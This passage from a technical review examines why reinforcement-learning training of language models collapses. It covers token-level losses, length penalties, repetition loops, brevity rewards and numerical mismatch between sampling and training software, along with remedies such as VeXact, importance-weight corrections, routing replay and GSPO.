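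### Counting every token equally

The DAPO team came to the same division because of the gibberish and repetition in their longest samples. They argued that averaging within each response punishes such text too weakly. It also gives too little credit to good reasoning in long correct answers. Their token-level loss adds up the contributions of all the tokens in a group and divides once, by the group's total length:

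$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i |o_i|}\sum_i\sum_t m_{i,t}\right]$$

The earlier group of eight had two correct answers at +1.73 and six wrong ones at −0.58. If seven of the answers are 1,000 tokens long and the eighth, a wrong one, loops for 10,000, the looping answer gets one eighth of the total weight under GRPO. Under the token-level loss it gets 59%, because it has 10,000 of the 17,000 tokens. Each of its tokens counts 4.7 times as much as under GRPO, and each token in the other answers counts about half as much.

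*DAPO* reports that the token-level loss made training more stable and the growth in length healthier, but it added only one point to the AIME score. Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research*, a newsletter review of this work, supports the idea but calls for more replication.

The token-level loss can also make training less stable when long answers are mostly wrong, because most of the update then goes into making text less likely. GRPO's advantages sum to zero, so the upward and downward pushes balance when every response has equal weight. In the example, the token-level loss multiplies +1.73 by 2,000 tokens and −0.58 by 15,000, so the total downward push is 2.5 times the upward one. The token-level loss also gives more weight to long answers that are repetitive but correct, if the verifier accepts them.

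### Answers cut off at the limit

A response that reaches the length limit usually has no final answer, so the verifier marks it wrong. For example, two attempts might use the same sound method under the DAPO team's limit of 20,480 tokens. One finishes after 20,400 tokens and earns 1. The other would need 20,600, so the software cuts it off and it earns −1. The update then makes the same steps more likely in one response and less likely in the other. This noise gets worse as responses approach the limit, when a clear signal about length would be most useful.

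DAPO first tried overlong filtering, which masks truncated responses so that their tokens contribute nothing to the loss. Training became much more stable, and accuracy improved. But masking treats a sound argument cut off at the length limit the same way as a phrase repeated until the limit, so a model that has started to loop gets no direct signal to stop.

Their second remedy, soft overlong punishment, adds a length term to the reward:

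$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{up to } 16{,}384 \text{ tokens} \\ \dfrac{16{,}384 - |o|}{4{,}096} & \text{from } 16{,}384 \text{ to } 20{,}480 \text{ tokens} \\ -1 & \text{beyond that} \end{cases}$$

A response of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the 4,096-token margin, so it loses 0.5. At that length, a correct answer scores 0.5 instead of 1, and a wrong answer scores −1.5 instead of −1. A correct answer that just fits within the limit scores 0, which is still higher than the −1 for a short wrong answer. The penalty therefore discourages length without giving a wrong answer a higher reward than a finished correct one. Interconnects calls it the most minor of DAPO's changes.

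### From loops to gibberish in the ARC25 log

Runaway length can be hard to cure once it appears. *Iteration 30. Solve RL Collapse* (2025), for example, is an engineer's log of attempts to train an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, in which the solver has to infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids. The model answered each puzzle by writing a program. The limit of 1,024 tokens was ample, since solutions averaged about 400 tokens and only a few came close to the limit.

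Rewards improved at first, but after about 5,000 steps, or 12 passes through the puzzles, the model began repeating the same text until it filled all 1,024 tokens, and the reward collapsed. The engineer had masked truncated responses in the first experiments, and later wondered whether they should have received a reward of 0 instead.

The next step was a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of any token that has already appeared. The software usually divides a positive logit by the penalty. At 1.05, the higher of the two settings in the log, a logit of 20 falls to 19.05, which cuts the token's odds against an unused token by a factor of 2.6. If a loop has made the next token 10,000 times as likely as any alternative, it remains about 3,900 times as likely, so the loop continues. The penalty also lowers the scores of tokens that healthy text has to repeat, such as variable names and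 brackets in a program.

With the penalty on, the engineer began to see gibberish as well. Some combinations of the penalty and unmasked truncated responses prevented collapse, but then the reward stopped improving. Restarting from the original model with either change didn't avoid the problem.

The later experiments used a higher learning rate to trigger the collapse sooner. The engineer suspected that the reward favoured bad programs that could run, but a simpler reward gave the same result. In those runs, the truncated outputs contained gibberish instead of the repeated phrases seen earlier. The model seemed to get one token wrong and then stray from the task. Training without 4-bit quantization, a compressed storage format for the weights, ran twice as fast but didn't prevent the collapse.

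A stronger KL penalty helped most. The engineer raised its weight as high as 0.04, which kept the model closer to its starting point and seemed to delay the truncated responses, but they still appeared eventually. The effect on reward was unclear. None of the changes recorded in the log fixed the problem. The log is also weak evidence about causes because every later run kept a mild repetition penalty, so either the penalty or the training itself could have caused the gibberish.

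### Stopping a bad response early

The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) lends some support to the suspicion that one bad token can derail a response. It describes software that aborts a response when the model samples a token that is likely to be gibberish. The token must be rare, and its probability must be less than about 0.14 times what it would be if all tokens were equally likely (at least 2 nats below uniform). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that threshold is about one in 700,000.

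The model's predictions were usually still reasonable just before the flagged token appeared. In the examples the ZAYA1 team checked, one of the most likely tokens, often "the", would have continued the text sensibly. The three most likely tokens typically had 70% of the probability between them. The rest was spread over many unlikely tokens, and the sampler picked one of these by chance.

Longer responses are more likely to contain a nonsensical token. If such tokens together have a probability of one in 10,000 at each position, a 1,000-token response has about a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a 20,000-token response has about an 86% chance.

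The ZAYA1 team suggest min-p sampling as a remedy for gibberish. It excludes any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. With a fraction of 0.05 and a top token at 0.6, the cut-off is 0.03, which removes the long tail of unlikely tokens. But min-p can also make a loop permanent, whereas ordinary sampling always leaves some chance of escape. If the repeating token has a probability of 0.97, the cut-off is 0.0485, and no other token can reach it because the rest total only 0.03. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) proves that a loop has no exit if this happens at every position in it. Raising the temperature after applying the cut-off doesn't help, because only one token is left to choose from.

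Loops need a different stopping rule. The Chinese company MiniMax used one when it trained the model in *MiniMax-M1* (2025) with CISPO, a relative of GRPO. According to a summary of the report, the software ends a response once 3,000 consecutive tokens have each had a probability above 0.99. If every token had a probability of exactly 0.99, the model would sample a different token about once every 100 tokens on average, so a run of 3,000 suggests that the probabilities are much closer to 1.

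The rule uses only the model's certainty, so it can detect a loop without comparing phrases, but it would miss gibberish. It also acts only after 3,000 wasted tokens. MiniMax introduced the rule to prevent unstable gradients and also changed numerical precision and optimizer settings, so the run's stability doesn't show how much the rule contributed.

### When rewards for brevity destroy the reasoning

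Developers often want shorter answers, because generating tokens costs money and time. But a reward for brevity can cause the opposite collapse, in which the model cuts out the working it needs. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,200 steps under several such rewards. In one set of runs, a correct answer of $\ell$ tokens earned

$$r = 1 + 0.3\left(1 - \frac{\ell}{8192}\right)$$

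so 1,000 tokens earned 1.26 and 4,000 earned 1.15. Some runs also applied a length term to wrong answers, with a weight $\beta$. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 and the mean number of tokens per answer. Before training, the model scored 88.8% with 5,553 tokens.

| Step | β = 0, first seed | β = 0, second seed | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.8% / 2,778 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 88.0% / 3,366 | 86.8% / 3,874 |
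| 800 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 67.8% / 970 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 62.8% / 832 | 82.8% / 1,812 |
| 1,200 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 59.6% / 591 | 65.8% / 901 | 61.8% / 991 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

At step 400, all five runs looked successful, with shorter answers and almost no loss of accuracy, but four of them later collapsed. Even the first run, which Lee and colleagues call stable, did worse on harder problems by the end. Its score on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level questions, fell from 55.3% to 33.2%.

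Lee and colleagues mainly blame the length term for wrong answers. When all 16 answers in a group are wrong, a length penalty makes their rewards differ slightly, and dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies the difference, as in the choices13k example. In a group of two, wrong answers of 1,000 and 1,010 tokens get advantages of +1 and −1, the same as answers of 1,000 and 4,000 tokens would. The problem is that a trivial difference in length can produce as large an update as a difference in correctness. No advantage in a group of 16 can exceed about 3.9, so Lee and colleagues are wrong to claim that the advantages grow without bound as lengths converge.

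The evidence against the wrong-answer term is weaker than it looks in the table. As printed, the formula for these runs subtracts $\beta(1-\ell/8192)$ from a wrong answer's reward, which penalises *short* wrong answers, but the explanation depends on a penalty for long ones. GRPO-LEAD, another reward in the comparison, gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length, yet accuracy under it fell to 55.8%. One of the two runs without the term also collapsed. If half of all such runs collapse whether or not they use the term, three out of three would collapse by chance one time in eight.

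Every collapsed run did reward shorter correct answers, and the same magnification happens there. A model that is right 90% of the time has a 19% chance of getting all 16 attempts right. When it does, the rewards differ only because of the brevity bonus, so the model learns only to write shorter answers. Without the bonus, it would learn nothing from that group. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this second route to collapse and use it to explain the failed run with $\beta = 0$. They also found a possible warning sign. About 200 steps before accuracy fell, the share of groups with identical rewards rose above 50% in the collapsing runs, but it stayed below 35% in the stable ones.

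The proposed remedy, ACOER, rewards brevity only in correct answers and measures length against a budget that follows the recent average. The bonus starts at a weight of 0.02, grows by 2% when accuracy holds up, and shrinks by 5% when accuracy has dropped by two points or more. After 1,200 steps, the model scored 88.4% on MATH500 with 2,134 tokens per answer, a 62% reduction. Accuracy on the hardest fifth of difficulty levels still fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. Ordinary GRPO, which doesn't reward brevity, had already cut the average to 4,091 tokens by step 1,000 without losing accuracy. GRPO's length bias therefore doesn't always make answers longer, at least when the starting model is already wordy.

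### Adding a length penalty or multiplying by it

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, argue that adding a length term to the reward causes the trouble, because a model can then gain by being brief whether or not it solves the problem. At every strength of additive penalty they tried, answers quickly got shorter and the task reward got worse. Training collapsed when they used a reward modelled on the one for Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model.

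Their method, GR³, multiplies the task reward $R$ by a factor that depends on length:

$$\hat{R} = R \cdot \frac{1}{1 + 0.33\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length in the group. A correct answer of average length earns 0.75, one half as long earns 0.86, and one twice as long earns 0.60. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length, so the model can't profit from brevity alone. Li and colleagues chose 0.33 after checking that a correct answer of average length would almost never get a negative advantage.

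The table shows their results for a 7B model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's reasoning.

| | AIME 2024 | Tokens | LiveCodeBench | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.4% | 13,213 | 37.7% | 11,496 |
| GRPO | 57.1% | 11,079 | 42.4% | 10,956 |
| GR³ | 60.1% | 7,923 | 41.6% | 7,504 |

The gains in mathematics came with 28% fewer tokens than GRPO used. In coding, GR³ cut tokens by a similar percentage, but its accuracy was almost a point lower.

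A length penalty can still reduce accuracy when it applies only to correct answers. Li and colleagues tested an additive penalty of this kind from earlier work. After 800 steps, the model trained with the stronger setting scored 60.5% on MATH500 with 1,265 tokens per answer, compared with 87.2% and 5,788 tokens for GRPO. On the harder AIME problems, the same model still wrote about 10,400 tokens per answer and matched GRPO's accuracy. It had learned to shorten its answers too much on easier problems, where correct answers are common and the penalty therefore applies most often. This fits the second route to collapse that Lee and colleagues describe.

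Multiplying the reward by a length factor doesn't always help either. In *RPO*, Yi, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a factor that favours shorter-than-average answers and kept the resulting reward between 0.5 and 1. Adding this to ordinary GRPO lowered mean accuracy over six benchmarks from 49.1% to 47.8% in a 1.5B model and from 65.6% to 63.6% in a 7B model, averaged over three runs. These losses are far from a collapse. The lower limit may be partly responsible for them, because if wrong answers start with a reward of 0, the formula raises it to 0.5, the same reward that a correct answer of average length or longer earns.

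The same length reward worked better with RPO, a method that gives the model most of an earlier response and trains it to write only the rest. Mean accuracy rose from 47.5% to 51.7% in the smaller model and from 63.6% to 67.8% in the larger one. Yi and colleagues attribute the difference to the shared opening. It makes the responses in a group vary less in length, so the length reward adds less noise to the update.

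## How numerical differences between sampling and training break a run

Most training systems use one program to sample responses and another to compute updates. The two programs can give the same token somewhat different probabilities even when the model's weights are identical, as they are just after a response is sampled. This training-inference mismatch can make a run collapse even when the reward and the data are sound.

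### Why identical weights give different probabilities

Generating responses takes a lot of computing, so developers usually use programs built for speed, such as vLLM and SGLang. A training program such as FSDP or Megatron then processes the finished responses again to compute the gradient. The sampling program generates a response one token at a time, while the training program processes all the tokens in parallel. Both do the same mathematics, but they add numbers in different orders and sometimes store them in different formats.

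The order of addition matters because computers round the results. BF16, a common 16-bit number format, keeps only eight significant binary digits and can't represent 257. Adding 1 to 256 therefore gives 256, and so does adding another 1. Adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258. Graphics chips usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which shrinks these errors but doesn't remove them. The remaining errors carry through from one layer of the model to the next.

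The order of addition can also change within a single program, because the program splits a large sum into blocks whose size can depend on how many requests it is handling. The same prompt may then get slightly different probabilities depending on which other prompts share its batch. Zhang, Ding and colleagues point out that results also differ between Nvidia's H100 and A100 chips, because the two use different instruction sets.

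Most of the differences are tiny, but some change which token is most likely. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares sampling and training software on a sentence written by Qwen3-8B. After "The problem states", the most likely token was "that" in the sampling software but a colon and a line break in the training software, which gave it a probability of 0.56.

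Reinforcement learning is on-policy when the model learns from responses that its current policy sampled, and off-policy when another policy sampled them. Yao, Liu and colleagues show that separate software makes a nominally on-policy run off-policy. In simplified notation, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{sample}}}\big[R(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\text{train}}(a)\big]$$

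where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $R(a)$ is the reward for response $a$, and the two policies are the same model run by the two programs. The formula follows the gradient of the expected reward only if the two policies are equal.

If the sampling and training programs compute different probabilities, the update can favour a token that is no better than the alternative. Suppose the training program gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.50, while the sampling program gives them 0.52 and 0.48. If both lead to a reward of 1, a correct update would leave their probabilities unchanged on average. With the mismatch, the first token's logit gets an average push of $0.52 - 0.50 = +0.02$, because the token is sampled more often than its training probability implies. GRPO removes the push here by subtracting the group's average reward, but the push remains at positions where the responses that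 reach them earn more or less, on average, than the rest of the group.

Systems that sample with older weights while training continues add staleness to this mismatch.

### How small errors add up

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the errors multiply. If the training program gives every token a probability 1.001 times that of the sampling program, the ratio for a response of 10,000 tokens is

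$$1.001^{10{,}000} \approx 22{,}000$$

Real errors go in both directions and partly cancel. If token errors were random, independent and typically 0.1% in size, the total error would grow with the square root of the length, and the ratio for the whole response would typically be within about 10% of 1. With 1% errors, it would typically be within a factor of 2.7 of 1.

GRPO computes its ratios token by token, so a factor of 22,000 wouldn't enter its update directly. The calculation shows how much the sampled responses can differ from those the training program's version of the policy would write. It also affects corrections that multiply the ratios together.

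The errors are not spread evenly over tokens. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derived a formula that separates the disagreement between the programs from the token's own probability. If $p$ is the token's probability in the training program and $q$ its probability in the sampling program, then

$$k = \frac{p}{q} = p + (1-p)e^{\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

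The term $\varepsilon$ is the difference in log-odds. If the training program gives a token twice the odds that the sampling program does, then $e^{\varepsilon} = 2$, and the ratio $k$ is 1.9 when $p$ is 0.1 but only 1.01 when $p$ is 0.99. Yu, Zhao and colleagues found that the typical size of $\varepsilon$ barely depended on the model's confidence, so the ratios differ most from 1 for unlikely tokens.

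### The four failed Qwen3-14B runs

Mismatch became a leading suspected cause of collapse in 2025, after Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) described four failed GRPO runs on Qwen3-14B-Base in *When Speed Kills Stability*. The runs trained the model to solve problems over several turns using tools. Each step sampled 16 responses to each of 64 prompts. The on-policy experiments made one update from all 1,024 responses, while the off-policy ones split them into mini-batches of 256 and made four updates. The learning rate was $10^{-6}$ throughout.

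In all four runs the gradient norm exploded and the model collapsed. Liu, Li and colleagues first investigated the common causes, but none of the standard fixes worked. Because even the simpler on-policy experiments failed, they began to suspect the training software instead of the algorithm.

The runs used Nvidia L20 chips, and the hardware seems to have mattered. *LLM-RL Training Stability* (Lu, 2025), a summary of this and related work, reports the mismatch on three types of chip, measured as the average log ratio between the sampling and training probabilities of the sampled tokens.

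| Chip | Average mismatch |
|---|---|
| H20 | 0.0005 to 0.001 |
| L20 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| A100 | 0.01 to 1 |

Lu also reports that a training run that collapses on L20 chips can become stable immediately when resumed from a checkpoint on H20 chips. This is good evidence for a numerical cause, since the weights and algorithm stay the same. But restarting also changes the random draws, so the comparison needs a control that resumes from the same checkpoint on L20 chips. On A100 chips, switching off the cascade attention optimisation greatly reduced the mismatch between sampling and training.

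Tool use may worsen the mismatch between sampling and training. Lu suggests that tool output often differs from the model's usual text, so the model samples more low-probability tokens, where the mismatch is largest. Xue, Zheng and colleagues found that multi-turn tool training from base models with only a verifier's reward consistently failed, with exploding gradients and entropy collapse. The kind of task may therefore itself cause runs to fail.

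Liu, Li and colleagues have since revised their account, limiting its claims to the runs that support them and correcting several derivations and readings of figures. The four failures don't show how many similar runs kept improving. To test whether mismatch causes collapse, researchers need to repeat a failing run with the mismatch removed and everything else unchanged.

### Removing the mismatch with VeXact

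*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* reports this test. It introduces VeXact, a sampling program that uses the same model code as the FSDP training program and always adds numbers in the same order. VeXact's probabilities match the training program's bit for bit. The paper compares models trained with VeXact to the same models trained with vLLM.

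The team first used REINFORCE to train the dense model Qwen3-1.7B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates only a few of its subnetworks for each token. They made one update per batch and used no clipping, so neither stale samples nor clipping could affect the result. They also trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, using a batch size of 64 and mini-batches of 16.

| Algorithm and model | Sampling software | Training reward | AIME 2024 reward |
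|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, Qwen3-30B-A3B | vLLM | Fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280 | Fell from 0.293 to 0.067 |
| REINFORCE, Qwen3-30B-A3B | VeXact | Reached 0.753 | Reached 0.534 |
| GRPO, Qwen3-1.7B | vLLM, recomputed probabilities | Fell from 0.87 to 0.40 by step 650; near zero after step 1,665 | – |
| GRPO, Qwen3-1.7B | vLLM, recorded probabilities | Fell to about 0.4 | – |
| GRPO, Qwen3-1.7B | VeXact | Stayed around 0.93 | – |

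The smaller model's REINFORCE run was also unstable with vLLM and much more stable with VeXact. For GRPO, the team repeated the comparison with two more random seeds, with Llama-3.2-1B, and with the DAPO team's math problems. VeXact was more stable each time. This is strong evidence that mismatch alone can cause collapse, at least in mathematics, the only subject tested. The GRPO runs used small models, and the main REINFORCE comparisons used a single seed.

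The two vLLM rows for GRPO differ in the denominator of the importance ratio. In one, the training program recomputes the probability of each sampled token before it changes the weights, and in the other, it uses the probability that the sampling program recorded. The decline occurred in both rows.

A token might have had a probability of 0.30 in the sampling program and 0.33 in the training program before the update. If the update raises the training program's probability to 0.36, the recomputed ratio is $0.36/0.33 = 1.09$, which measures only how far learning has moved the policy. The ratio with the recorded probability is $0.36/0.30 = 1.2$ because it also includes the mismatch between the two programs.

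The VeXact team found that recomputation distorted the updates from wrong answers more than those from right answers. This bias can build up over many steps. Probabilities recorded during sampling give the correct ratio, but the training program still computes the gradient. An update that improves the model in the training program may not improve it in the sampling program, which generates the next batch of responses.

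To check this, the team measured how the log-probabilities of sampled tokens changed after updates in the first ten steps of a run on grade-school mathematics. With the mismatch, 17.3% moved in the opposite direction to the sign of their advantage. With VeXact, the team report that every token moved in the right direction. That result is surprising and needs replication, because even without a mismatch all the tokens share the same weights, and an update that moves one in the right direction can easily move another in the wrong one.

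The experiments also show that developers can watch the wrong warning signal. With recomputation, two common estimates of KL divergence stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was falling. These estimates compared the training program's old and new probabilities, not the sampling program's. Lu recommends comparing the two programs' probabilities directly, and reports that a spike in this measure often comes before a collapse.

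A much larger model failed in a similar way. According to vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026), the company Fireworks reported a run on GLM-5.2 in which the reward collapsed around step 20. The KL divergence between the sampling and training programs was only about 0.013, but clipping discarded roughly 45% of the tokens. A run in which the two programs matched bit for bit had no tokens clipped and remained stable.

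### How one token can start an entropy explosion

The sampling and training programs can give a single token very different probabilities even when the average difference across a response is small. *LongCat-Next* (2026), which describes a model for text, images and sound from the Chinese company Meituan, reports this from training with a GRPO-based method. A token could have a probability above 0.4 in the sampling program and only about 0.01 in the training program, while the other tokens in the same response differed by about 0.001 on average.

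A token can ruin the rest of a response if the sampling program picks it often but the training program gives it a low probability, because everything that follows builds on that token. The LongCat-Next team counted the responses in each batch in which at least one token differed by more than 0.4 between the two programs. As entropy rose sharply, this count and the gradient norm rose too, and the reward then fell.

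This pattern doesn't establish which change came first, because high entropy can itself increase the mismatch. A more random policy samples more unlikely tokens, whose ratios are the most sensitive to numerical error. Larger errors make the next update noisier, which can raise entropy again. Either higher entropy or a larger mismatch could start this cycle.

Importance weights can't fully correct for the mismatch. The standard weight is the training probability divided by the sampling probability, here $0.01/0.4 = 0.025$, so the bad token has little effect on the update. But the tokens after it have weights close to 1, so they count almost in full even though the training program's policy would seldom have reached that point in the text. In the LongCat-Next runs, truncated importance weights and a related correction delayed the entropy explosion by only a few steps.

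Averaging over the whole response hides a large mismatch on a single token. If one token in a 10,000-token response has a ratio of 0.025 and the rest match exactly, the geometric mean of the per-token ratios is $0.025^{1/10{,}000} \approx 0.9996$, which no sensible threshold would flag. The Meituan team instead set a limit on the absolute difference between each token's sampling and training probabilities and filtered out data that exceeded it. They say this kept the noisy data out of training.

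### Reweighting or discarding the mismatched samples

Importance weights correct for responses that came from a different policy. If the training program gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the sampling program gave it 0.1, the token appears half as often as it should, so the weight doubles its contribution. The weights remove the bias if they are applied exactly, but a few of them can be enormous.

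Li and Liu (2025) analyzed the trade-off between bias and variance. Weights for individual tokens correct the choice of each token but not the text that came before it, which leaves a bias that can grow with the square of the response length $T$. A weight for the whole response has no bias, but its variance can grow as $(1+\chi^2)^T$, where $\chi^2$ measures the mismatch at one token. With $\chi^2 = 0.001$ and 10,000 tokens, that factor is again about 22,000, and a handful of responses could dominate the update.

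Developers therefore limit the weights. Swift's *training inference mismatch* defines the usual terms. Truncating lowers a large weight to a ceiling, while masking discards the token or response. In the table, $k$ is the training probability divided by the sampling probability before the update, and the developer sets $C$ and $\lambda$.

| Correction | Weight | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated importance sampling | $\min(k, C)$ | Bias wherever the ceiling applies |
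| Masked importance sampling | $k$ if $k \le C$, otherwise 0 | Loses whatever the discarded samples could have taught |
| IcePop | $k$ between 0.5 and 5, otherwise 0 | Discards mainly unlikely tokens |
| Calibrated importance sampling | $\min\big(k,\ 1+\lambda(1-p)\big)$ | Some bias remains, and $\lambda$ needs tuning |

Developers can also apply truncation or masking to the product of the weights over a response, but long responses then reach the limit more easily. According to Lu, DeepSeek-V3.2's training avoids this by averaging the log ratio over the tokens. It discards a response only if the average is too high and the response has a negative advantage, on the reasoning that a good answer remains useful even if it came from a somewhat different policy.

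Yu, Zhao and colleagues proposed the calibrated version, whose ceiling is lower for tokens that the model is confident about. They measured the mismatch in a trained mixture-of-experts model and calculated that correcting it with exact weights could make the worst-case error of a GRPO update more than twenty times as large as it would be without correction. Their method had the highest average score over five mathematics benchmarks on all three models they tested. It depends on a safeguard that stops the ceiling from getting too close to 1. Without it, average accuracy dropped from 34.8% to 29.0% because rounding of the stored probabilities began to affect the correction.

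Reports conflict on which correction works. The VeXact team got closest to their zero-mismatch GRPO run by truncating weights token by token and also rejecting whole responses with too much mismatch. The rejection worked better when they measured the mismatch before the update than when they compared the sampling program with the updated policy, a comparison that also includes what the model has learned. Lu favours masking whole responses over truncating their weights. In *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), truncating weights token by token was the only one of several corrections that prevented collapse. Most of the others delayed it, but the eventual collapse was more complete than with no correction.

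The thresholds could explain part of the disagreement. The VeXact paper notes that developers mostly choose them by trial and error, because they rarely have a run without mismatch to compare against. A correction also acts only after the sampling program has written the response, so it can reduce the weight of bad text but can't supply the text that a matched program would have written.

### Matching the software and the number formats

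Engineers can prevent the mismatch by checking every kernel (a low-level routine that runs on the graphics chip) and making the training program use the same ones as the sampling program. In *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, the vLLM and TorchTitan teams describe a run on Qwen3-1.7B in which this gave identical probabilities in sampling and training. Lu reports that the model learned faster and finished with higher rewards, but the software ran about 2.4 times slower.

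Much of the slowdown comes from fixing the order of the additions. Fast sampling software constantly adapts its calculations to the number of requests it is handling, and a fixed order gives up some of that speed. Keeping the two programs matched may also take more engineering whenever developers change the model's design or update either program.

A less demanding option is to use the same number format for training and sampling. In *Defeating the trainer-generator*, Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-0.6B with an asynchronous version of GRPO in four configurations. The model failed to learn in all the configurations where the training and sampling programs calculated at different precisions, and only in those. In one kind of mismatch, the training program used the more accurate 32-bit format while the sampling program used BF16, so greater accuracy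 on one side can do harm if the other side doesn't match it.

The same principle applies to FP8, an 8-bit format that speeds up sampling. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) reports that when sampling used FP8 and training used BF16, the mismatch grew with the size of the mixture-of-experts model. Using FP8 for both effectively removed the part of the mismatch that FP8 had caused, but it also makes training less precise.

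FP16 reduces rounding errors without using more memory than BF16. It keeps eleven significant binary digits instead of eight, so it can represent 257, and the sum of 256, 1 and 1 is 258 in any order. But FP16 covers a much narrower range, with a largest value of 65,504, so software usually has to rescale gradients to keep small ones from vanishing and large ones from overflowing.

The evidence on FP16 is mixed. Qi and colleagues, cited by the VeXact team, found that reinforcement learning was more stable with FP16 than with BF16. Zhang, Li and colleagues report that changing precision was not enough to prevent collapse in their experiments. Both results are plausible, because finer rounding makes each error smaller, but the two programs can still do their calculations differently.

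### Routing replay and GSPO for mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models have an extra source of mismatch. In each expert layer, a small router scores the subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to those with the highest scores. If two experts score almost the same, a rounding error can change which one the router picks. The token then passes through different weights, and the layer's output can change abruptly.

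Yu, Zhao and colleagues compared a mixture-of-experts model with a dense one. In the dense model, the sampling and training programs' logits differed only slightly, about as much as expected from BF16 rounding. The mixture-of-experts model had many small differences too, but also some very large ones, which became more common as the programs chose different experts in more layers. Rounding could explain the small differences, and these different choices accounted for much of the rest.

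Routing replay removes that disagreement by recording which experts the sampling program chose for every token and making the training program use the same ones. Ordinary rounding errors remain, and the system has to store and transfer the choices for every token and layer. Large systems for tool-using agents save computation by reusing stored results for text they have already processed, and Lu notes that replay makes this reuse hard to guarantee.

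Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) is a relative of GRPO that replaces the separate token ratios with one ratio for the whole response:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}\right)^{1/|o_i|}$$

The exponent makes $s_i$ the geometric mean of the token ratios. If every token in a 10,000-token response has a ratio of 1.001, GSPO uses 1.001 rather than the product of the ratios, which is about 22,000. If one token has a ratio of 3 because the router picked another expert, and the rest have a ratio of 1, $s_i$ is 1.0001. Random changes in routing therefore have little effect on GSPO, which makes it attractive for these models.

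The drawback is that averaging can hide a single token that has derailed the text, a problem the LongCat-Next team also found in other corrections based on whole responses. GSPO's clipping is also cruder, because it affects all the tokens in a response together. The formula doesn't correct the mismatch by itself, because if the training program computes both probabilities, the ratio contains no information about the sampling program.

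According to Lu's summary, the KAT-Coder team considers random variation within the sampling program the main problem. The team found that repeated calculations of the same probabilities varied about 100 times as much in mixture-of-experts models as in dense ones. It therefore calculates each sampled token's probability eight times with the sampling program and uses the average as the old probability. On Qwen3-235B-A22B, runs with a single recorded or recomputed probability crashed after 60 to 80 steps, while the run with the averages kept improving. Lu does not say which training algorithm these runs used.

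### Whether the mismatch is fixed or grows during training

Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that mismatch depends on how training has changed the weights, and that developers should treat it as an optimisation problem. They dispute the view, shared by most of the accounts so far, that it is a property of the software and hardware.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 of the DAPO team's problems, with the policy gradient in REINFORCE form. Around step 300, validation accuracy collapsed and the mismatch rose. The gradient norm had been growing, although a useful gradient should shrink as a model fits its training data. They concluded that noise increasingly dominated the updates.

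When Zhang, Li and colleagues lowered the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$, the mismatch stayed small. The programs and number formats had not changed, so a fixed amount of rounding noise can't explain the difference. They hypothesize that large updates move the weights into regions where small numerical errors have large effects. The weights also move less at each step when the learning rate is lower, so part of the benefit may be that the mismatch is only delayed.

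Their remedy lowers the learning rate only when that seems necessary. In their runs, the average response suddenly grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100, well before the collapse. They derived an upper limit on the gradient error caused by the mismatch, and this limit grows with the square of response length. When responses triple in length, the limit rises ninefold, although the actual error may rise less.

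The schedule halves the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. Each interval is about 1.8 times the number of steps before this surge occurs. The first cut came at step 204 for Qwen3-4B-Base, so its rate would reach the minimum by about step 800. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the first cut came at step 160. For both models, the gradient norm and mismatch remained stable, and peak validation accuracy was higher than with a constant rate.

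Zhang, Li and colleagues also tested whether the number of passes through the data could set the schedule instead, but it was a poor guide to when training would fail. A run on a quarter of the problems collapsed at a later step than the run on the full set, after more than four times as many passes, and a run on only 2.5% of them still improved for 300 steps.

These results show that the mismatch varies, but they don't show that the numerical causes are secondary. In the VeXact experiments, removing the mismatch was enough to keep training stable, without a special learning-rate schedule. Both findings can be true if rounding errors start the problem and the state of the weights determines how much those errors matter. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) points out that there are still few studies of the mechanism. The two teams also used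 different models and data, so their results don't show which remedy would work better on the same failing run.

The schedule also lowers the learning rate when responses grow longer, which happens in healthy runs such as R1-Zero's, so it could slow a run that was in no danger of collapsing. The factor of 1.8 comes from observations of a few models, not from theory.

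## How stale samples, learning rate and falling likelihoods lead to collapse

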